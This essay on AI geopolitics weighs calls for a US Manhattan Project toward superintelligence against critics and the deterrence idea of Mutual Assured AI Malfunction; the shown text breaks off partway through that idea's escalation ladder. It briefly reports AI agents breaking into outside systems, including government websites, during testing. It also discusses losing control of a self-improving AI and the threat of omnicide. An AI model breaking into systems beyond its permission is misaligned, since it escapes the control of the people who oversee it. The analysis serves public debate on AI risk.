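# Would an American race to superintelligence make the world safer? Aschenbrenner, the US-China Commission and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

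## The calls for a US government project to reach superintelligence first

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2024 American writers and officials have argued over whether the United States should try to reach the most powerful forms of it first. Supporters of a race think an American win would leave the world safer than a Chinese win or a close finish. Critics think the attempt could itself cause a disaster. Three documents are central to the dispute: Leopold Aschenbrenner's series of essays from June 2024, a congressional commission's recommendation from that November, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

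Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and their abilities grow rapidly. If that took only a year or so, a small lead (the months or years by which one country's AI is ahead of its closest rival's) could become a very large gap in power. One risk is loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop a powerful AI system. Another is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model.

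The usual historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, the secret program under US Army command that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States started it partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and dropped two of the bombs on Japan in August 1945.

### The authors and their interests

Aschenbrenner worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He then founded Situational Awareness, an investment fund with the same name as his essays, which invests in companies that stand to gain from the AI build-out. A government program that spent trillions on chips and power would benefit many of them. That is a reason to check the factual premises of his argument against other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

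Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, and has advised two AI companies, xAI and Scale AI. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, later chaired a national security commission on AI for Congress, and invests in AI and military technology. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and works for the Pentagon. In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale and hired Wang to lead its effort to build superintelligence. The three had warned in their paper that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for an AI monopoly, but they had not objected to private companies building advanced AI. Wang's move is therefore consistent with the paper, though he is now competing to build superintelligence himself.

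### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His main claim, which he calls descriptive rather than normative, is that no government will leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up once it understands what superintelligence is. But he also makes a normative case, calling The Project the only sane option available and arguing for it through much of the chapter.

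The forecast depends on how governments behave when a threat gets close. Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the spring of 2020. In late February few American politicians took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb started more slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got about $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 the American committee in charge spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects a similar delay with AI and then a scare. The scare might come from AI helping novices make bioweapons, AI hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs. He puts the change of mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, the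 intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence in 2030.

Aschenbrenner does not expect literal nationalization, though he doesn't rule it out. He describes a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. He points out that private companies would still have an unusually large role for a project involving weapons of mass destruction, since no company may own a finished nuclear weapon.

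Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would be reason enough for a government project. He argues that a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and that an American lead is worth nothing if China can copy the weights. Protecting them would take vetting, constant monitoring and physical defenses that only a state can provide. He also wants a proper chain of command, because he thinks superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. He would rather trust courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders than a chief executive or a nonprofit board.

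His most interesting argument is the one about safety, because it concerns who could decide to slow down. He imagines that in the middle of the intelligence explosion, measurements of the newest system look ambiguous, and waiting three months before the next training run would bring more confidence. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He argues that competing companies would have a commercial reason to press on and regulation would move too slowly, but a single project could choose to give up part of its lead to be more careful. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident the government would handle this competently, only that start-ups would do worse.

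Aschenbrenner would build two coalitions around the project. He models the inner one on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would join, along with Japan and South Korea for their role in the chip supply chain, and other core democratic allies. He models the outer coalition on Atoms for Peace, the American offer of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology. Countries outside the inner coalition, including some non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and get a promise that nobody would use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

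### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essays came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a similar idea to Congress. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The Commission can recommend but not legislate. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, sent on November 19, 2024 after all 12 members voted to approve it, contains 32 recommendations. In the first of the ten it marked as most important, the Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

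The Commission spelled out two measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which the government uses to give defense orders priority with suppliers. Suppliers fill DX orders before ordinary rated orders, marked DO, and fill both before commercial orders. If a chipmaker or electrical equipment manufacturer could not fill every order on time, the AGI program would get its goods first.

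Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission left the details to the executive branch. So the Commission and Aschenbrenner roughly agree on the form of the project.

They differ on nearly everything that was supposed to make the project safe. The recommendation appears in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. Its pages on AI cover chips, cloud computing, data, talent and the Chinese military's use of AI. They mention the worry that AI could rush commanders into bad decisions in a crisis, and a short box describes China's "surface-level" part in talks on AI safety. Neither the chapter nor the rest of the report discusses how to keep an AGI under human control, or what the United States would do with its lead. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who went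 through the report on the day of its release, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all of them in the passages recommending the race.

Axios asked the commissioners about loss of control. Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way". His comparison assumes that whoever builds the system will control it, which is what Axios was asking about. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said he was more worried about complacency.

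### Is China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, supported the call for a race by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely replied in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, that the Commission had offered no evidence for this. He called the case for a militarized race "threadbare" and compared it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet advantage in long-range missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four such missiles, while the United States had dozens.

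The Commission's own findings showed the United States ahead in most of what AI development requires. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67 percent of the global cloud market, while the three largest Chinese ones held roughly 8 percent. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind. But the American lead in talent shrank between 2019 and 2022, as the share of elite AI researchers working in China rose from under 3 percent to 12 percent and the American share fell from 65 percent to 57 percent.

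None of this refutes Helberg, since a country that is behind can still be racing. But his claim needs evidence about China's aims and effort, and on that point Lovely's criticism holds up. People usually cite a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as evidence of China's ambitions. The plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used. Lovely compared that with a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market in the same year. The target looks more like industrial policy than preparation for a machine that would overturn the balance of power.

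Kuiken made a different argument, which doesn't depend on evidence of a race. He told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. A few months later The Washington Times (2025) quoted him saying of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model startled American observers in January 2025, gave him a real example. But a standing assumption of this kind can justify any program, because no finding about Chinese AI could count against it.

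Ngor Luong's *Two Loops*, a staff paper from March 2026, is the Commission's best public account of Chinese strategy since then, and it suggests that China is not sprinting to superintelligence. It describes a strategy of open models and wide adoption. Most Chinese labs publish their model weights and charge little, developers around the world build on these models, and factories and robots that run on them produce data for improving them. Luong distinguishes the "general AI" in official documents from AGI, because its aim is to raise productivity in particular industries rather than to rival the human mind. Spending is consistent with this strategy. In 2025 four American companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments, while the main Chinese cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by one estimate (another put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion). The largest American training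 run in Luong's comparison used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If Chinese labs would build much larger systems as soon as they had the hardware, the restraint is temporary. Xi Jinping called for a nationwide mobilization on AI in April 2025, but according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, his goal was self-reliance in chips, software and models, and American restrictions had prompted much of the demand for it. Some companies have more ambitious goals than those in the state documents. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the firm's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan that ends in superintelligence.

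More recent American assessments still describe a contest over the use of AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from August 2026, describes China as competing "on a different axis", deployment. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. This competition is serious, and the chairmen treat it as a security threat, but it isn't a secret dash for AGI. A crash program to build AGI would do little to stop American companies from choosing cheap Chinese models.

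### An Apollo program instead

Some people who wanted a large national effort thought the Commission was wrong to model it on the Manhattan Project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) proposed the Apollo moon program as the model instead. Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They preferred Apollo because it was public and civilian and its technology spread through the economy, while the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one device. By their figures, each program cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today.

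They think AGI will resemble electricity or computing more than a bomb. If so, the country that uses it most widely will gain most, and keeping the knowledge secret would mainly slow Americans down. Secrecy would also reduce public trust. They cite nuclear power, which they say caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but never lost its association with the bomb. A pure building contest might also favor China, which was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. Their program would pay for wider adoption, energy, data, safety research and alternatives to today's dominant methods, along with diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from escalating.

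Chessen and Martell disagree with Aschenbrenner about secrecy, the point he cares about most. He wants secrecy because he expects that a single stolen file would give a rival a decisive weapon. They don't believe AI will provide such a weapon, so they see its spread as a goal rather than a security failure. They do want to protect expensive models from theft, but they say little about what happens if an intelligence explosion makes one model worth more than everything else combined. Calling the project Apollo would also do little to reassure Beijing, because the original Apollo program was a race against the Soviet Union. Kuiken cited both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of government contracting with industry.

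### What Washington did

Congress did not create the program. A year later, in 2025, the Commission's top recommendation was instead a single agency for "economic statecraft" that would bring together the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions.

Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program to Axios, had become the Commission's chair and vice chair by the time it released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026. Yet Radio Free Asia's account of the report mentions no AGI program. According to that account, the Commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. A short news article could leave out a minor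 item among 30 recommendations, but it would be very unlikely to leave out a renewed call for a Manhattan Project.

In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission uses AI and the Department of Energy's computers and data to speed up scientific research. As of December 2026 the government has announced no project to build AGI, and private companies still develop the leading American models.

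Aschenbrenner was right that the state would not stay on the sidelines. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Something like the scare he predicted also happened. The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that broke into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. But this did not set off a race. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On September 29, the heads of the top AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI's dangers a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October, *A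 Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as far from consensus on the government's role.

The forecast could still come true, since Aschenbrenner gave it until 2028. A secret project is also possible, and he notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But the version he described requires Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and the leading labs to merge, and either would be hard to hide.

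## How a lead over China is supposed to bring safety

Aschenbrenner needs the American lead for two purposes. It has to be long enough to win the contest for military power, and it has to leave time for making superintelligence safe. His argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on military research. They could get through a century of progress in less than a decade.
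2. A lead of one to three years could therefore decide a war. His comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.
3. Even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.
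4. China can compete. It builds power plants faster than the United States, its chips are good enough, and it can steal algorithms or model weights from poorly guarded American labs.
5. A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never turn against him.
6. A treaty would not hold, since either side could break out with a crash program and be decisively ahead within months.
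7. So only a healthy lead for the democracies leaves room for caution. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China a deal: no interference in Chinese affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules.

The military figures are at least consistent with one another. If a decade brings a century of progress, each year brings ten years of it, so a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of technology, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal only ten. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is little evidence of whether a technological lead could disarm a nuclear power. That part of the argument depends on inventions nobody has made yet, and on building them in huge numbers before the other side catches up.

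### What the lead has to pay for

Aschenbrenner imagines a safety pause of six months rather than three. If the United States starts 24 months ahead, it is still 18 months ahead after the pause. If it starts two months ahead, China catches up after two months and is four months ahead by the end. This is why he thinks the size of the lead could matter so much.

Pausing uses up some of the lead a country needs in order to dominate. If a decisive lead is at least a year, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, a country that wants to pause for six months and still dominate afterwards has to start at least 18 months ahead. If it started only 12 months ahead, the pause would leave it with too small a lead to dominate.

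Aschenbrenner also thinks that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could be decisive. That would make the race easier to win, but the leader would also give up more with each month of delay, just when Aschenbrenner wants it to be willing to delay.

### How long the lead is now

No published measurement of the American lead comes close to 24 months. Most compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between the countries.

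For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. But customers could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and on that date the gap was only 52 days.

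The lead is longer on other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months on its own general index since January 2026. Cybersecurity is closer to what a military would care about. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch in October, compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from the institute's own hacking tests. Two slightly older Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

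The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

| Measurement | Lead in months | Left after a six-month delay |
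|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 3 | 3 short |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 2 short |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | 2 short to 1 left |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 0 to 1 left |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 left |

These figures don't settle how far ahead the United States is. Leading American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese labs may also be holding models back. A lab can also raise its scores by training on a rival's outputs, so a high score doesn't show that it could have reached the frontier alone. Still, for the lead to be two years, American labs would need unreleased models well over a year ahead of their public ones.

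China has not outbuilt the United States in AI computing power. Aschenbrenner expected electric power, more than chips, to limit the largest computing clusters, and pointed out that in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Chinese labs are months behind with about a seventh of the hardware, which makes it doubtful that more American chips alone would produce a two-year lead.

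Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that he said only that the United States could have a safe lead if it stopped giving its secrets away, not that it already had one. In his view, a gap of three to seven months is a reason to lock down the labs and build faster. Much of his argument therefore depends on whether the gap can grow.

### Could AI research widen the gap?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

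METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

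Suppose the twofold figure is right, and a Chinese lab starts three months behind and keeps to the old pace. After a year, the American leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace, and the Chinese lab has made 12. The Chinese lab is then where the leader was seven and a half months earlier. If both speeds stayed constant, that lag would take almost four years from the start to reach 24 months. Chinese labs can also use AI in their own research, so they probably won't stay at the old pace.

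A faster pace also increases the military value of each month of lead. At double speed, a four-month lead amounts to eight months of progress at the old pace, but safety researchers still have only four months to work. So a faster pace helps with Aschenbrenner's first purpose, military advantage, much more than with his second, time for safety work.

If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. At that pace, a lead of a few months might become the enormous gap that Aschenbrenner describes, though the leader would have very little time to use it carefully.

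METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some support to Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its advantage is know-how that a spy could steal.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

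A longer lead makes caution possible, but the leader still has to choose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that choice.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

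When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning is then also roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose safety of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the odds of disaster are even. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety.

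The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the model's formulas give a 42 percent chance of disaster when all capabilities are public, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows any capability, including its own. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners on safety, while teams that know nothing about capabilities have to choose one level of safety for all cases. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always safest, but that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and risk-taking counts for more than skill.

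Aschenbrenner can find support in this, because the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. Merging the American labs would also reduce the number of teams, and in the public case with the same settings, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent.

Enmity is the problem for Aschenbrenner. Halving it in the two-team case lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent, but he says the free world's survival is at stake, which puts enmity, *e*, close to 1. His offer to share the benefits and leave China alone should reduce China's enmity, since it would make an American victory less terrible for Beijing. But he would make the offer only once the outcome is clear, too late to do much to calm the race.

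The model's assumptions are also more favorable to Aschenbrenner's plan than his own are. In the model, the leader can spend its whole lead on safety, because a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one. Aschenbrenner's leader has to keep enough of the lead to dominate, so it has less to spend on safety. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, while a real government would have to guess.

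### Does racing pay, and does it cause the race?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further, arguing that racing is against a country's own interest even if the country is likely to win. For much of the paper, they grant what supporters of racing believe: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner decisive power, national security depends on who gets that power, and other countries are racing or probably will.

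They set out the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers show only the order in which a country should prefer the outcomes:

| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the objections | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is better whatever the other country does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of the numbers. They lower the payoff when both race, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not end up dominant. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own. With these changes, shown in the bottom row, a country does best by doing whatever the other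 does, whether that is racing or holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise against taking the numbers literally, but if one did, a country should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of the other racing is below two in three.

One of their reasons for expecting more danger bears directly on METR's finding. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of models lasts half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to work with it. They also list five kinds of catastrophe, including a preventive war and a gradual handover of power to AI systems, and point out that solving the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend would remove only one of them.

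They doubt that a lead would bring dominance, because a rival keeps improving too. A very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with only today's models but give no decisive advantage over a country slightly behind. Catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier, and a rival can steal the model or sabotage the data center. An intelligence explosion might open a larger gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, nobody would have the advantage.

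Aschenbrenner could accept a good deal of this. His argument requires a lead of years in most cases, and he demands better security because he agrees that theft would erase it. He could also say that the criticism doesn't apply to him, because his critics define a racer as one that puts speed first and avoids slowing itself down, while he wants the leader to slow down at the critical moment. That is a fair point about the end of his plan, but the lead has to come first. Until it exists, his advice to build faster and keep China back is hard to distinguish from the racing his critics warn against.

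Aschenbrenner's strongest reply is about the case where China races no matter what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what the United States should do in that case, which they call unrealistic because a country's decision to race depends partly on what its rivals do. An American race would give China a reason to fear American dominance and to conclude that mutual restraint is impossible, so warning that China will race could make it more likely to do so.

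Aschenbrenner would answer that China doesn't need American essays to notice superintelligence. He expects both the Communist Party and Washington to take it seriously once they see soaring AI revenue, trillion-dollar computing clusters and AI that does the work of software engineers. If he is right, American restraint would only give China time to catch up. But much of that progress has been visible for a while, and Luong still found no Chinese sprint in March 2026. Beijing could change course, but Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if a Chinese sprint is close to certain, and the evidence so far doesn't support that.

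### Treaties and first strikes

Aschenbrenner argues against arms control on the grounds that a country that cheated would gain too much. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret program to build more would have changed little. With AI, a few months of cheating might give a country total dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that frontier AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, although they admit that more efficient algorithms would make cheating easier to hide.

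Aschenbrenner's premise also weakens the case for his own plan. If a few months are so valuable that no government could resist breaking a treaty to gain them, a government seems unlikely to give up six months of its lead for safety. He can answer that a country two years ahead would feel less pressure, but then the plan works only with a lead far longer than any in the public measurements.

Aschenbrenner expects a tight race to leave no margin for safety, and says that even a narrow American win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. He also expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least initially, because each side would want to disable the other's computing clusters before it fell permanently behind. The deal he proposes is partly meant to prevent such a last-ditch attack.

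But China would have the strongest reason to attack when it could see that it was losing and could still do something about it, which may well be before the United States is sure enough of victory to offer terms. China would also find the terms hard to trust, because they would depend on a promise of noninterference from a country that, if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, could soon destroy China's nuclear forces and break the promise without serious consequences.

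## Why rivals might sabotage a bid for superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not sabotaging the American project before the United States is sure enough of winning to offer terms. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China, like any great power that saw a rival nearing superintelligence, would try to disable the rival's project first. They want governments to base a policy of deterrence on that expectation.

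### The strategies they reject

Under a hands-off strategy, the government would leave AI developers alone, let chipmakers sell to anyone, and let companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't consider this a serious security policy, because it would give terrorists and hostile states the same dangerous tools as everyone else.

Under a moratorium, all sides would stop developing AI, either now or once tests found a hazardous ability such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on too. Aschenbrenner dismisses treaties for much the same reason. He concludes that the United States has to win, while Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that an agreement needs a threat of force behind it.

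That leaves monopoly, in which one project gets far ahead of all the others. An international consortium could run it, as in the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Hendrycks and his co-authors say policymakers have shown less interest in that version, so they concentrate on a national project, an idea they attribute to the USCC. They picture the government sending AI chips and top researchers to a compound in the American desert, which satellites would easily spot and missiles could reach. A large share of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because many of the best people in the field are Chinese nationals. The plan also works only if China does not interfere with a project that would end with the United States either dominating it or losing control of a superintelligence.

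The Commission proposed something slightly different. It asked for AGI rather than superintelligence, but it defined AGI as a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, so the difference is small. It also wanted contracts with existing companies, while the desert compound is closer to Aschenbrenner's secure site for a few hundred core researchers. But contractors' data centers are also visible from space, so the objection applies to both plans.

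In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that nobody could hide a trillion-dollar data center and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. He estimated that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the main American labs. He worried that Beijing could pressure them through their families and that firing them would badly hurt the labs, but he didn't accuse them of spying.

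### The possible outcomes of an American project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang show the possible results of a US project in a branching diagram. If China sabotages the project, the two countries escalate. If it doesn't, one country gets ahead and starts an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. If that country loses control of the recursion, the result is "omnicide", the death of everyone. If it keeps control and develops a superweapon, it crushes the other country.

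In the most surprising branch, China leaves the project alone, the United States wins the race, and its researchers keep control of the recursion, but the recursion produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China, a nuclear power, has now seen the United States try to gain a monopoly and treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls extreme escalation the typical outcome of an American project to build superintelligence, but its diagram of possible outcomes can't establish that, since it gives no probabilities. Aschenbrenner would put much more weight on the branch where the United States wins, and he would object that no branch ends with the winner offering the loser a settlement. But that omission matters little if Beijing wouldn't trust such an offer.

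### Why a rival loses either way

The argument is that if the United States were about to build superintelligence, China would have a reason to stop the project without having to predict whether the United States could control the system. If the United States kept control, it could use the system against China. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger, including China.

A system that stays under control is still dangerous because AIs could quickly build better AIs. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of OpenAI, which he thought had about 200 researchers. It might replace them with 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. On paper, that would be 50,000 times as much research labor, although experiments would still take chips and time. Hendrycks thinks an AI that helps people make bioweapons probably wouldn't tempt a superpower to sabotage it, because such weapons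 are mainly useful to weaker actors and superpowers share an interest in keeping them rare. An AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do, would be far more provocative.

The case for expecting a loss of control is less solid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that a recursion at full speed would lead to a loss of control by default, because people could not follow research at that pace, let alone correct it. Hendrycks also cites the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, but by his account they think people *might* lose control, which is a weaker claim. The dilemma doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because even a modest chance of losing control would be enough to alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that it should alarm the builder's allies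 too.

A race could also make officials more willing to gamble. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Nobody knows what risk a real government would accept, but the suggestion fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams that dread a rival's victory cut back on safety.

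*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) made a similar argument two months before *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argued that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. The United States has little need to race for superintelligence unless it will give a decisive advantage, and in that case China has every reason to stop an American project. Aschenbrenner cannot easily reject this argument, because he insists that the advantage will be decisive.

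### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to start. They describe an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a training run fail or disappoint without revealing why.
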